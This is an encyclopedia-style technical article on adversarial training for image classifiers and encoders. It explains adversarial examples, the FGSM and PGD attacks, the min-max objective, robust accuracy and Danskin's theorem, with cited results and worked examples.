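# Adversarial training of classifiers and representations

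## Adversarial examples, encoders and heads

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. It alters each training example, within a small fixed limit, in the way that most damages the model's output, then trains the model on the altered example instead of the original. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, where the problem is easy to see: a network that classifies a photograph correctly can give a wrong answer with high confidence after a change too small for a person to notice. Some studies apply adversarial training to the whole classifier, while others apply it only to the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers that many different tasks can use.

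### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one of $k$ labels. For an image, $x$ is a vector with one entry per colour value, so a 32 by 32 pixel photograph with red, green and blue values for each pixel has 3,072 entries. A neural network computes $f$ through a series of layers, and the adjustable numbers in those layers are its parameters, $\theta$. The last layer usually produces a confidence for every label, and $f$ returns the label with the highest confidence.

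The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how bad the network's output for $x$ is, given the correct label $y$. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. This loss is about 0.11 when that confidence is 90% and about 2.30 when it is 10%. Ideally, training would minimise the risk, which is the expected loss over every input the model might receive. The distribution of those inputs is unknown, so training instead minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the available examples, as *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya, 2019) explains.

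Training lowers the loss using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter rises. It repeatedly moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The same calculation can instead hold the parameters fixed and find the gradient for the input. For a picture, this shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, and an attacker changes the values accordingly to increase it.

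### What an adversarial example is

The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The three researchers computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then moved every colour value by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The amount was 0.007 in the network's internal units, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

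Small changes to many input entries can add up to a large change in a model's output. If a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $w \cdot x$, then adding $\eta$ to the input shifts the sum by $w \cdot \eta$. If every entry of $\eta$ is $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, with its sign matched to that of the corresponding weight, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of entries and $m$ is the average size of the weights. The possible shift therefore increases with the number of entries. With $n = 150{,}000$, $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1/255$, the sum grows by about 5.9, although each entry changes by only 1/255. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this is also the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks, arguing that designers make these networks behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. The argument shows that linearity is enough to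 produce adversarial examples. The evidence that it is the main cause in deep networks is less direct, and comes from the success of an attack derived from the linear account on many of them.

Random noise of the same size has very little effect, because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the two on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

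Research on adversarial training mostly uses "adversarial example" for an input changed slightly, within set limits, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers a wider definition that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it started from a clean image and whether or not it succeeds. He points out that if only successes counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. The narrower sense is still used in the taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, and in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which both describe an input that stays close to a real one and changes the model's output.

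### Where the idea came from

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the mathematical idea behind adversarial training in papers of 1939 and 1945. He proposed judging a procedure by its largest possible risk and choosing the procedure for which that maximum is smallest. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) cites Wald as the origin of its min-max formula for adversarial training, in which an adversary picks the worst permitted change to each input and the parameters are trained to do best against that change.

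The attacks have a separate history that predates their use on images. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. Biggio and Roli complain, with some justice, that many later papers date the field to 2014.

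In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues discovered that deep networks with excellent test results fail in this way too. They searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label to $x + r$, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. They found a change that was hard to see for every sample they tried on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all the pictures they altered for it "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow, a co-author, recalls coining the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. He also credits Battista Biggio's group with finding gradient-based attacks on neural networks at about the same time and publishing them earlier in 2013. The search by Szegedy's group was slow. A year later, the one-step method behind the panda picture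 made it practical to generate fresh adversarial examples throughout training.

### The perturbation set and its radius

A claim that a model resists small changes means little until someone says which changes count. The perturbation set $S$ contains all the changes $\delta$ that the adversary may make to an input. Usually it contains every change of size at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is its radius. Size needs a measure, or norm, and two are common:

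$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, so an adversary with an ℓ∞ limit of $\varepsilon$ may alter every colour value in the picture by up to $\varepsilon$. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, so an ℓ2 limit restricts the combined change across the whole image. On a 32-by-32 colour picture with values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets the adversary move one colour value by half its range, or move all 3,072 values by a little more than 2/255 each.

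The most common radius for small colour images is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this radius lets each value change by up to 8, about 3% of the range. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. A value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, because the altered picture must still be a valid picture. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that attack programs clip values that fall outside the range. Mądry and colleagues write the same radius as $\varepsilon = 8$ because they use the 0 to 255 scale, on which the panda example needed a radius of 1.

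Some researchers disagree about what the limit is for. Mądry and colleagues chose their set of allowed changes so that the altered image would look like the original to a person. Goodfellow calls it a misconception that the changes should be small in order to be imperceptible. In his account, the limit exists because having people label every attacked image would be too expensive. If a change is too small to turn a cat into a dog, the tester can reuse the original label, so the limit should be as large as possible without allowing changes that would make that label wrong.

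Goodfellow uses MNIST digits to show why the choice of norm matters, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The closest pair from different classes, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart in the ℓ2 norm. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 by 4.8 but leaves it clearly a 4. An ℓ2 limit large enough to allow this harmless noise would therefore also allow a real change of digit. In the ℓ∞ norm, the noise is smaller (0.3) than the distance between the closest pair from different classes (0.76). Goodfellow also says that games with norm limits are tools for basic research and poor models of real attacks, since a real attacker has no reason to stay within such a limit.

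### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, which Biggio and Roli list as the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. The attacker can use the parameters to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to any input, which is all the panda attack required. A black-box attacker may be able to send inputs and read the outputs, but knows little or nothing else.

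Few real attackers have white-box access, but NIST assumes it in order to test a system against the worst case. Under this assumption, the defender commits to a model and the attacker then adapts to it. Goodfellow regards that order as the main reason the problem remained unsolved. A defender who sees the attack first can train on it and usually wins.

Keeping a network's parameters secret helps only partly, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Mądry and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. One of their adversarially trained networks classified 87.3% of unchanged test images correctly. An attack that used the network's own gradients cut this to 50.0%, and the same attack computed on a separately trained copy cut it to 64.2%.

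### Standard accuracy and robust accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when a stated attack has searched the perturbation set for a change that breaks each one. Take a test set of ten photographs of cats and dogs:

| Photographs | Unchanged | Under the attack |
|---|---|---|
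| 1 to 5 | right | right |
| 6 to 9 | right | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong |

Standard accuracy here is 90% (9 of 10) and robust accuracy is 50% (5 of 10). Photograph 10 counts against both because the adversary may leave a photograph unchanged. For the same reason, true robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy.

Measured robust accuracy depends on the stated attack. If a weaker attack had failed to find the change that breaks photograph 9, the tester would have reported 60% for the same model. The measured figure is thus normally an upper bound, which a better attack may lower.

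Real networks can be much less accurate under attack than on unaltered inputs. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST digit classifier in the ordinary way to 99.2% standard accuracy, but the one-step attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. Their CIFAR-10 network, which they trained to resist attack, fell from 87.3% to 45.8% under the strongest attack they ran at a radius of 8/255.

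### Encoders and heads

So far the classifier has been a single function from picture to label. It is often useful to cut it in two. The encoder $g$ maps the input to a vector, $g(x)$, and that vector is the representation. The head $h$ maps the representation to a label, so that

$$f(x) = h(g(x)).$$

The encoder is usually every layer except the last, and the last layer is the head. For each label, the head then computes one weighted sum of the entries of $g(x)$, and the label with the largest sum is the prediction. The encoder has nearly all the parameters. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the encoder has roughly 23 million parameters and produces a vector of 2,048 numbers, while a new linear head for a ten-class task adds only 20,490 parameters.

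People reuse encoders because training one from scratch takes a lot of data and computing time, while training a head takes far less. An encoder that has learned to register edges, textures and shapes from millions of pictures is also useful well beyond the task it was trained for. A hospital with a few thousand labelled scans can take a pretrained encoder, one that someone else has already trained, and fit only a head to it. Another user can fit a different head to the same encoder for a different purpose.

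A classifier built on a pretrained encoder may inherit the encoder's flaws. NIST warns that organisations become more vulnerable to attack as they rely more on pretrained models. Szegedy and colleagues found an example in 2013. They took a network with about a billion parameters that had been trained without labels on some 10 million images from YouTube, froze it, and trained a head on its last layer to tell cars from everything else. Small changes to pictures of cars made the classifier miss them. They also found that, on MNIST, a classifier with a head on a frozen 400-unit encoder was slightly harder to fool than two networks trained as a whole. Bringing its accuracy to 0% took an average distortion of 0.086, against 0.058 and 0.065 for the other two.

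Adversarial training can have different goals for classifiers and encoders. If a classifier's label $f(x)$ is correct, then $f(x + \delta)$ should be the same label for every $\delta$ in the perturbation set. An encoder's representation should stay stable under the same changes and remain useful. Stability alone is trivial to achieve, since an encoder could return the same vector for every picture, but no head could then tell a cat from a dog. Usefulness is also harder to define than a correct label, because the people who train an encoder often do not know which tasks others will later use it for.

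## The min-max problem and how the worst-case input is found

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as one formula, and most later work starts from it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The min-max objective is easiest to read from the inside out. $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the loss on the changed input, measured against the original label $y$. The maximum over $\delta$ in $S$ is the highest loss that any permitted change can produce, and the search for that change is the inner maximisation. $\mathbb{E}$ averages these worst-case losses over inputs and labels drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimisation chooses the parameters $\theta$ that make this average as low as possible.

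Because the maximum is inside the average, the adversary chooses a separate change for each input. It knows $\theta$ when it chooses, so it is a white-box attacker. The perturbation set can also vary between inputs. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020) gives each training example its own radius, which is zero for examples that the adversary does not perturb.

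In practice, adversarial training averages over the available examples, as ordinary training does, and replaces the true maximum with the worst change that an attack finds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the trained objective as an approximation to the robust risk.

### What a small value would guarantee

A classifier picks a wrong label only if that label's confidence is at least as high as the correct label's. The correct label's confidence is then at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the worst-case loss on a photograph is below 0.69, no permitted change can make the classifier get it wrong. If the objective, which averages the worst-case loss over all inputs, is 0.07, at most about one input in ten can be misclassified after a permitted change, since each such input has a worst-case loss of at least 0.69.

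This guarantee would cover any attack that stays within $S$, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but not larger changes or inputs from a different distribution.

It also requires the true maximum, and an attack only gives a lower bound on that. If the worst change an attack finds gives a loss of 0.1, another permitted change might still give a loss of 5. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) likewise notes that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training minimises an upper bound. Reducing the lower bound does not guarantee that the worst-case loss also falls.

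Mądry and colleagues give an example of a weak attack making a classifier look robust. An earlier study had reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.7, on pixel values from 0 to 1, but had used only a one-step attack. An adversary who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

An exact search is possible for some networks. Tjeng and colleagues studied networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive value unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a solver can treat its state as a yes-or-no variable and search the combinations. For one MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the solver found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. Across the networks they tested, it also found more adversarial examples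 than a strong gradient-based attack did.

### The linear case, solved exactly

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximisation has a closed-form solution. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. The margin is $y(w \cdot x + b)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. The usual losses fall as the margin rises, so the adversary maximises the loss by minimising the margin.

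A change $\delta$ adds $y\,w\cdot\delta$ to the margin. As with the weighted sum that explained the panda attack, the best ℓ∞ change matches its signs to the weights, here with $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Each entry costs the classifier $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) = y(w\cdot x+b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

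Take $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $b = 0$, $x = (0.3, 0.1, 0.2)$ and $y = +1$. The margin is $0.6 - 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6$, and $\|w\|_1$ is 3.5.

| Radius ε | Worst-case input | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.6 | right |
| 0.1 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.25 | right |
| 0.2 | (0.1, 0.3, 0.0) | −0.1 | wrong |

No perturbation smaller than $0.6/3.5$, or about 0.17, can change the prediction.

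Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it had an error rate of 1.6%. The exact worst-case change at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25 raised this to 99%. They also noticed that training on the worst case resembles ℓ1 regularization, which adds a penalty on $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. In adversarial training, though, the penalty reduces the margin inside the loss, and unlike the ordinary penalty, its effect can fade once the model classifies an example with enough confidence.

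### The one-step method

Deep networks have no such formula. Their loss can have many separate peaks within the perturbation set, and Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) note in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* that no method can guarantee finding the highest one. They prove that their training algorithm converges, but they assume that the loss curves downwards in every direction as the perturbation varies, and so has a single peak. They acknowledge that deep networks do not meet this assumption.

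Over a short enough distance, however, a smooth loss is nearly linear. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta\cdot g.$$

The largest value of $\delta \cdot g$ under an ℓ∞ limit again comes from matching signs. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack behind the panda picture:

1. Compute $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$.
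2. Return $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, after clipping any value that falls outside the legal range.

FGSM needs only one gradient calculation. It is exact for the linear classifier above because the gradient there points along $-w$, so it returns the inputs in the table. It also works well on many deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues used it at a radius of 0.25 on an MNIST network, which misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%.

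FGSM measures the slope of the loss only once, at the original input, and then moves the full distance. If the slope changes along the way, the direction may be wrong by the end. An attack that took 20 smaller steps cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 45.8%, whereas FGSM at the same radius left it at 56.1%.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and measures the slope again before each one. In the ℓ∞ case it works as follows:

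1. Choose a random starting change $\delta$ within the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at $x + \delta$.
3. Add $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ to $\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
4. Project $\delta$ back onto the perturbation set by replacing any entry above $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ and any entry below $-\varepsilon$ with $-\varepsilon$. Then clip $x + \delta$ to the legal range of pixel values.
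5. Repeat from the second instruction for a fixed number of steps, and return $x + \delta$.

The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly inaccurate, since the attack increases the loss and usually follows the sign of the gradient. Maini, Wong and Kolter explain in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2020) that raw gradients at the original examples are typically too small to make efficient progress. Taking the sign discards their size and makes every step the same length.

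Two steps on the linear example show what the projection does. The radius is 0.15 and the step size is 0.1. The attack starts from $\delta = 0$ to keep the numbers simple.

| Stage | Change δ | Input | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| After step 1 | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.25 |
| Step 2, before projection | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.0) | −0.1 |
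| Step 2, after projection | (−0.15, 0.15, −0.15) | (0.15, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.075 |

The second step crosses the decision boundary, but only by leaving the perturbation set. Projecting the perturbation back into the set makes the prediction correct again, with a margin of 0.075, which matches the exact formula, $0.6 - 0.15 \times 3.5$. PGD has no advantage over FGSM on a linear model because the slope never changes.

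### How close PGD comes to the maximum

On a deep network, PGD might stop at a low peak of the loss and miss a much higher one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

The runs ended at different maxima. Two of these were typically about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and their directions from the original image were almost perpendicular. The loss dipped along the line between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point. Yet for any one example and network, the final loss values were close together, with no outliers.

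On these networks, one PGD run from a random point did about as well as any other, which supports using PGD in training, where there is no time for thousands of restarts. Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

The experiment cannot rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss, as the researchers acknowledge. Even 100,000 starts sample only a tiny part of a 3,072-dimensional space, and every run could miss a peak that gradient steps rarely reach. Also, when the losses from different starts are close together, some can still be high enough to change the predicted label while others are not, so restarts may still lower the measured accuracy.

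Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found networks on which the starting point mattered a great deal. One was an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, a cheap proposed defence that penalises large values in the outputs from which the network computes its confidences. They attacked it at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and did the same to an adversarially trained network:

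| PGD attack | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 0.01, 1 start | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| 200 steps of about 0.2, 1 start | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 starts | 5.0% | 88.0% |

The defence had made the loss surface harder to climb without removing the adversarial examples. On a network trained with a related defence, the loss on some images reached a high value from only a few of the 10,000 starts. The adversarially trained network was much more robust, which fits the findings of Mądry and colleagues, but its accuracy still fell by 7 points. Whether the losses cluster therefore depends on the network, so a tester has to check each time.

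More restarts do not help if the loss is flat. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, examined an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ changes and found first-layer units that ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are zero, and an ℓ2 adversary can push a few of them far past the threshold. But until a pixel crosses it, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The network had high accuracy against gradient-based ℓ2 attacks, but when Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that use only the predicted label, its accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2 was 11.3%.

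### Choosing the settings

The norm and the radius define the problem. The other settings affect only how well the attack solves it, so the tester should choose the values that make the attack strongest.

The norm determines the best direction for a step. The table applies a step of size 0.1 in each norm to the linear example:

| Norm | Direction of the step | Change to the input | Fall in margin |
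|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | sign of every gradient entry | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.35 |
| ℓ2 | the gradient, scaled to length 1 | (−0.087, 0.044, −0.022) | 0.23 |
| ℓ1 | largest gradient entry only | (−0.1, 0, 0) | 0.20 |

The ℓ2 result matches the exact solution of Salehi and Hassibi, in which the margin falls by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The ℓ1 rule is very slow on images because each step changes only one colour value. Tramèr and Boneh sped it up by changing all the entries with the largest gradients at once, using a percentile as the cut-off.

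The number of steps multiplied by the step size should be at least $2\varepsilon$, because a random start may put an entry at $+\varepsilon$ when its best value is $-\varepsilon$. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses $K$ steps of $2\varepsilon/K$, which allows exactly that distance. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses 20 steps of $0.25\varepsilon$, which allows $5\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of 2/255 at a radius of 8/255, which allows slightly less than $2\varepsilon$. If the steps are too large, the attack may jump over a narrow peak.

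Durgule found that the loss levelled off before the 20th step on a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. This suggests that the run had finished, but it may have stopped at a low local maximum. Average loss curves also looked similar for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies, so their shape is a poor guide to how robust a network is.

Random starts let the attack explore more than one route uphill. With several restarts, the tester keeps the most damaging result for each image. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues shows the combined effect of steps and restarts at a radius of 0.3:

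| Attack | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

Restarts do not necessarily change which model looks better. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts made PGD more successful on all four datasets, but the same type of model remained more vulnerable. Mądry and colleagues used one random start per attack during training, since the network trains on every example many times and the attack gets a new start each time.

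The loss that the attack maximizes is also a choice. The attacker wants a wrong label, but a label changes in a single jump and provides no gradient to follow, so PGD maximizes a substitute. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives two typical substitutes, cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares the network's output for the correct label with its outputs for the others. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that neither was reliable alone, and that using both in one run always made the attack stronger. The attack can also target each wrong label in turn. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) constructs a case in which this always succeeds, while ordinary PGD with two starts succeeds 75% of the time. AutoAttack, the common test of robust accuracy,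 also combines several attacks.

### Several perturbation types at once

A real adversary is not restricted to one norm. If $S_\infty$, $S_2$ and $S_1$ are the perturbation sets for three norms, the defender can replace $S$ in the objective with their union, $S_\infty \cup S_2 \cup S_1$. The adversary then chooses the most harmful type of perturbation for each input, so the inner maximum is the largest of the three separate maxima.

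The obvious method runs one PGD attack per norm and keeps the result with the highest loss. Maini and colleagues proposed multi steepest descent, which computes one projected step in each norm from the current $\delta$, keeps the one that gives the highest loss, and repeats from there. Unlike the separate attacks, it can switch norms between steps.

They trained CIFAR-10 networks with both methods and measured accuracy at radii of 0.03 (ℓ∞), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 12 (ℓ1):

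| Method used in training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attacks, keep the worst | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

An image counts towards union accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all three types of attack. Union accuracy therefore cannot exceed the lowest of the three individual accuracies, and it can be well below that when different images fail under different norms, as in the first row. *S2O* (2026) uses the same definition, but *Generalist++* (2025) calls the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies "union". For the first network above, that average would be 53.3%, far above its accuracy against an adversary that can choose between the norms.

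Even the union leaves out changes that mix two types, such as half the permitted rotation followed by half the permitted ℓ∞ noise. Tramèr and Boneh proved that mixing two norms does not help the adversary against a linear classifier, because the fall in margin is a weighted average of the falls that the two pure attacks would cause and so cannot exceed the larger of them. Rotations behave differently because they move pixels. A CIFAR-10 network trained against both ℓ∞ noise and rotations with shifts had 65.7% accuracy when the adversary had to choose one type for each image, but 56.0% when it could mix them.

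## Training a classifier on worst-case inputs

Adversarial training runs an attack inside an ordinary training loop:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images from the training set.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and attack every image in the batch.
3. Compute the average loss on the attacked images, using their original labels, and the gradient of that average with respect to the parameters.
4. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
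5. Repeat with the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and a run lasts for many epochs.

Adversarial training has to run the attack again each time an image comes up, because every update changes the network's parameters, and an adversarial example from an earlier epoch may no longer fool the network.

This greatly increases the computation needed for training. Ordinary training needs one gradient calculation per batch, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Mądry and colleagues used 7-step PGD on CIFAR-10, which needs seven calculations for the attack and one for the update, or about eight times as much computation. Their 40-step attack on MNIST needs 41 calculations, whereas FGSM needs only two. *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* describes the computation required by iterative attacks as a major drawback that limits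 the method's practical use.

### Danskin's theorem

The quantity that training should reduce for each example is the worst-case loss,

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The loop simply treats the attacked image as fixed and lowers the loss on it. But the worst change depends on $\theta$, so it is not obvious that the loop can ignore this dependence.

A theorem that Danskin published in 1966 gives a condition under which it can. Suppose that exactly one change $\delta^*$ reaches the maximum, and that the gradient of $L$ with respect to $\theta$ exists and varies continuously. Then

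$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

The linear classifier from the previous section confirms this. Its worst-case margin is $y(w\cdot x+b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$. For $x = (0.3, 0.1, 0.2)$, $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $y = +1$ and a radius of 0.1, the gradient of this formula with respect to $w$ is $(0.3-0.1,\; 0.1+0.1,\; 0.2-0.1)$, or $(0.2, 0.2, 0.1)$. This vector equals the worst-case input, which is also the gradient of the ordinary margin at that input. The loop would therefore find the right direction without using the formula for the worst-case margin.

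Mądry and colleagues used the theorem to justify taking the parameter gradient at whatever point PGD returns. They acknowledged that the theorem doesn't strictly apply at the kinks in ReLU networks, where the gradient jumps, though training should almost never land exactly on one. They also acknowledged that PGD finds local maxima, and at a local maximum the theorem covers only the part of the perturbation set in which that point has the highest loss. A training step then reduces the loss on the adversarial example that PGD found, but perhaps not on a worse one elsewhere. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends the theorem to functions with kinks and shows that the gradient at a point that is not a global maximum can be zero, which leaves training stuck even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

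The evidence that the method works anyway was experimental. The loss on attacked training images fell steadily throughout the runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### When several changes are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues also claimed a stronger result from the theorem, that if several changes to the input maximize the loss, a step against a nonzero gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false.

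With several maximisers, Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which $\phi$ changes as the parameters move in a direction $h$:

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^*} \; h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y),$$

where the maximum runs over all the worst changes. The original proof set $h$ equal to one of the gradients and correctly found that $\phi$ rises in that direction. It then assumed that $\phi$ must fall in the opposite direction. That holds for a smooth function but not for one with a kink. Cevher, in the lecture *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, gives the simplest case. If the loss is $\theta\delta$ and $\delta$ can be anything from −1 to 1, the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ is a maximiser. Choosing $\delta = 1$ gives a gradient of 1, but a step against it raises $|\theta|$.

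In that case the parameter is already at its best value. With two parameters, the gradient can also miss an improvement that exists. Suppose that changes A and B give the same worst-case loss, with parameter gradients $(2, 1)$ at A and $(-1, 1)$ at B. For a small step size $\eta$, the losses change as follows:

| Step | Loss at A | Loss at B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against A's gradient, $\eta(-2, -1)$ | falls by 5η | rises by η | rises by η |
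| Against B's gradient, $\eta(1, -1)$ | rises by η | falls by 2η | rises by η |
| Along $\eta(0, -1)$ | falls by η | falls by η | falls by η |

Following either gradient alone makes the worst case worse, and a smaller step reduces the harm without removing it. The direction that works is $(0, 1)$, which is one third of A's gradient plus two thirds of B's.

Exact ties may be rare in a deep network, but near-ties cause similar trouble. If the loss is 1.00 at A and 0.99 at B, a step of $\eta = 0.1$ against A's gradient lowers the loss at A to 0.50 but raises the loss at B to 1.09. Only a step below 0.01 would reduce the worst-case loss. In the previous section's PGD experiments, many separate maxima had similar losses, so near-ties may be common.

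Latorre and colleagues proposed an alternative called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which takes several maximisers into account. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that DDi was more stable than PGD and made CIFAR-10 networks robust faster early in training when the networks had smooth units and no batch normalisation, a common step that rescales values inside the network. Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why. Random starts may be part of the reason, because PGD can find A in one epoch and B in the next. The two steps together then move the parameters by $\eta(-1, -2)$, which lowers the loss at A by 4η and at B by η.

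DDi later did poorly in a test on text. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to judge whether film reviews were positive. Under an attack that misspells words, accuracy was 20.1% after ordinary training and 66.7% after DDi. But the DDi classifier gave nearly every answer with almost 100% confidence, so the attack had almost no signal for choosing misspellings. When the attacker rescaled the confidences to a normal range during the search, the accuracy of the unmodified DDi classifier fell to 22.9%. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that normalises the gradients, which had the same effect in other training methods. The result casts doubt on this implementation of DDi for text but does not affect the correction to the theorem.

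### Early results and the size of the network

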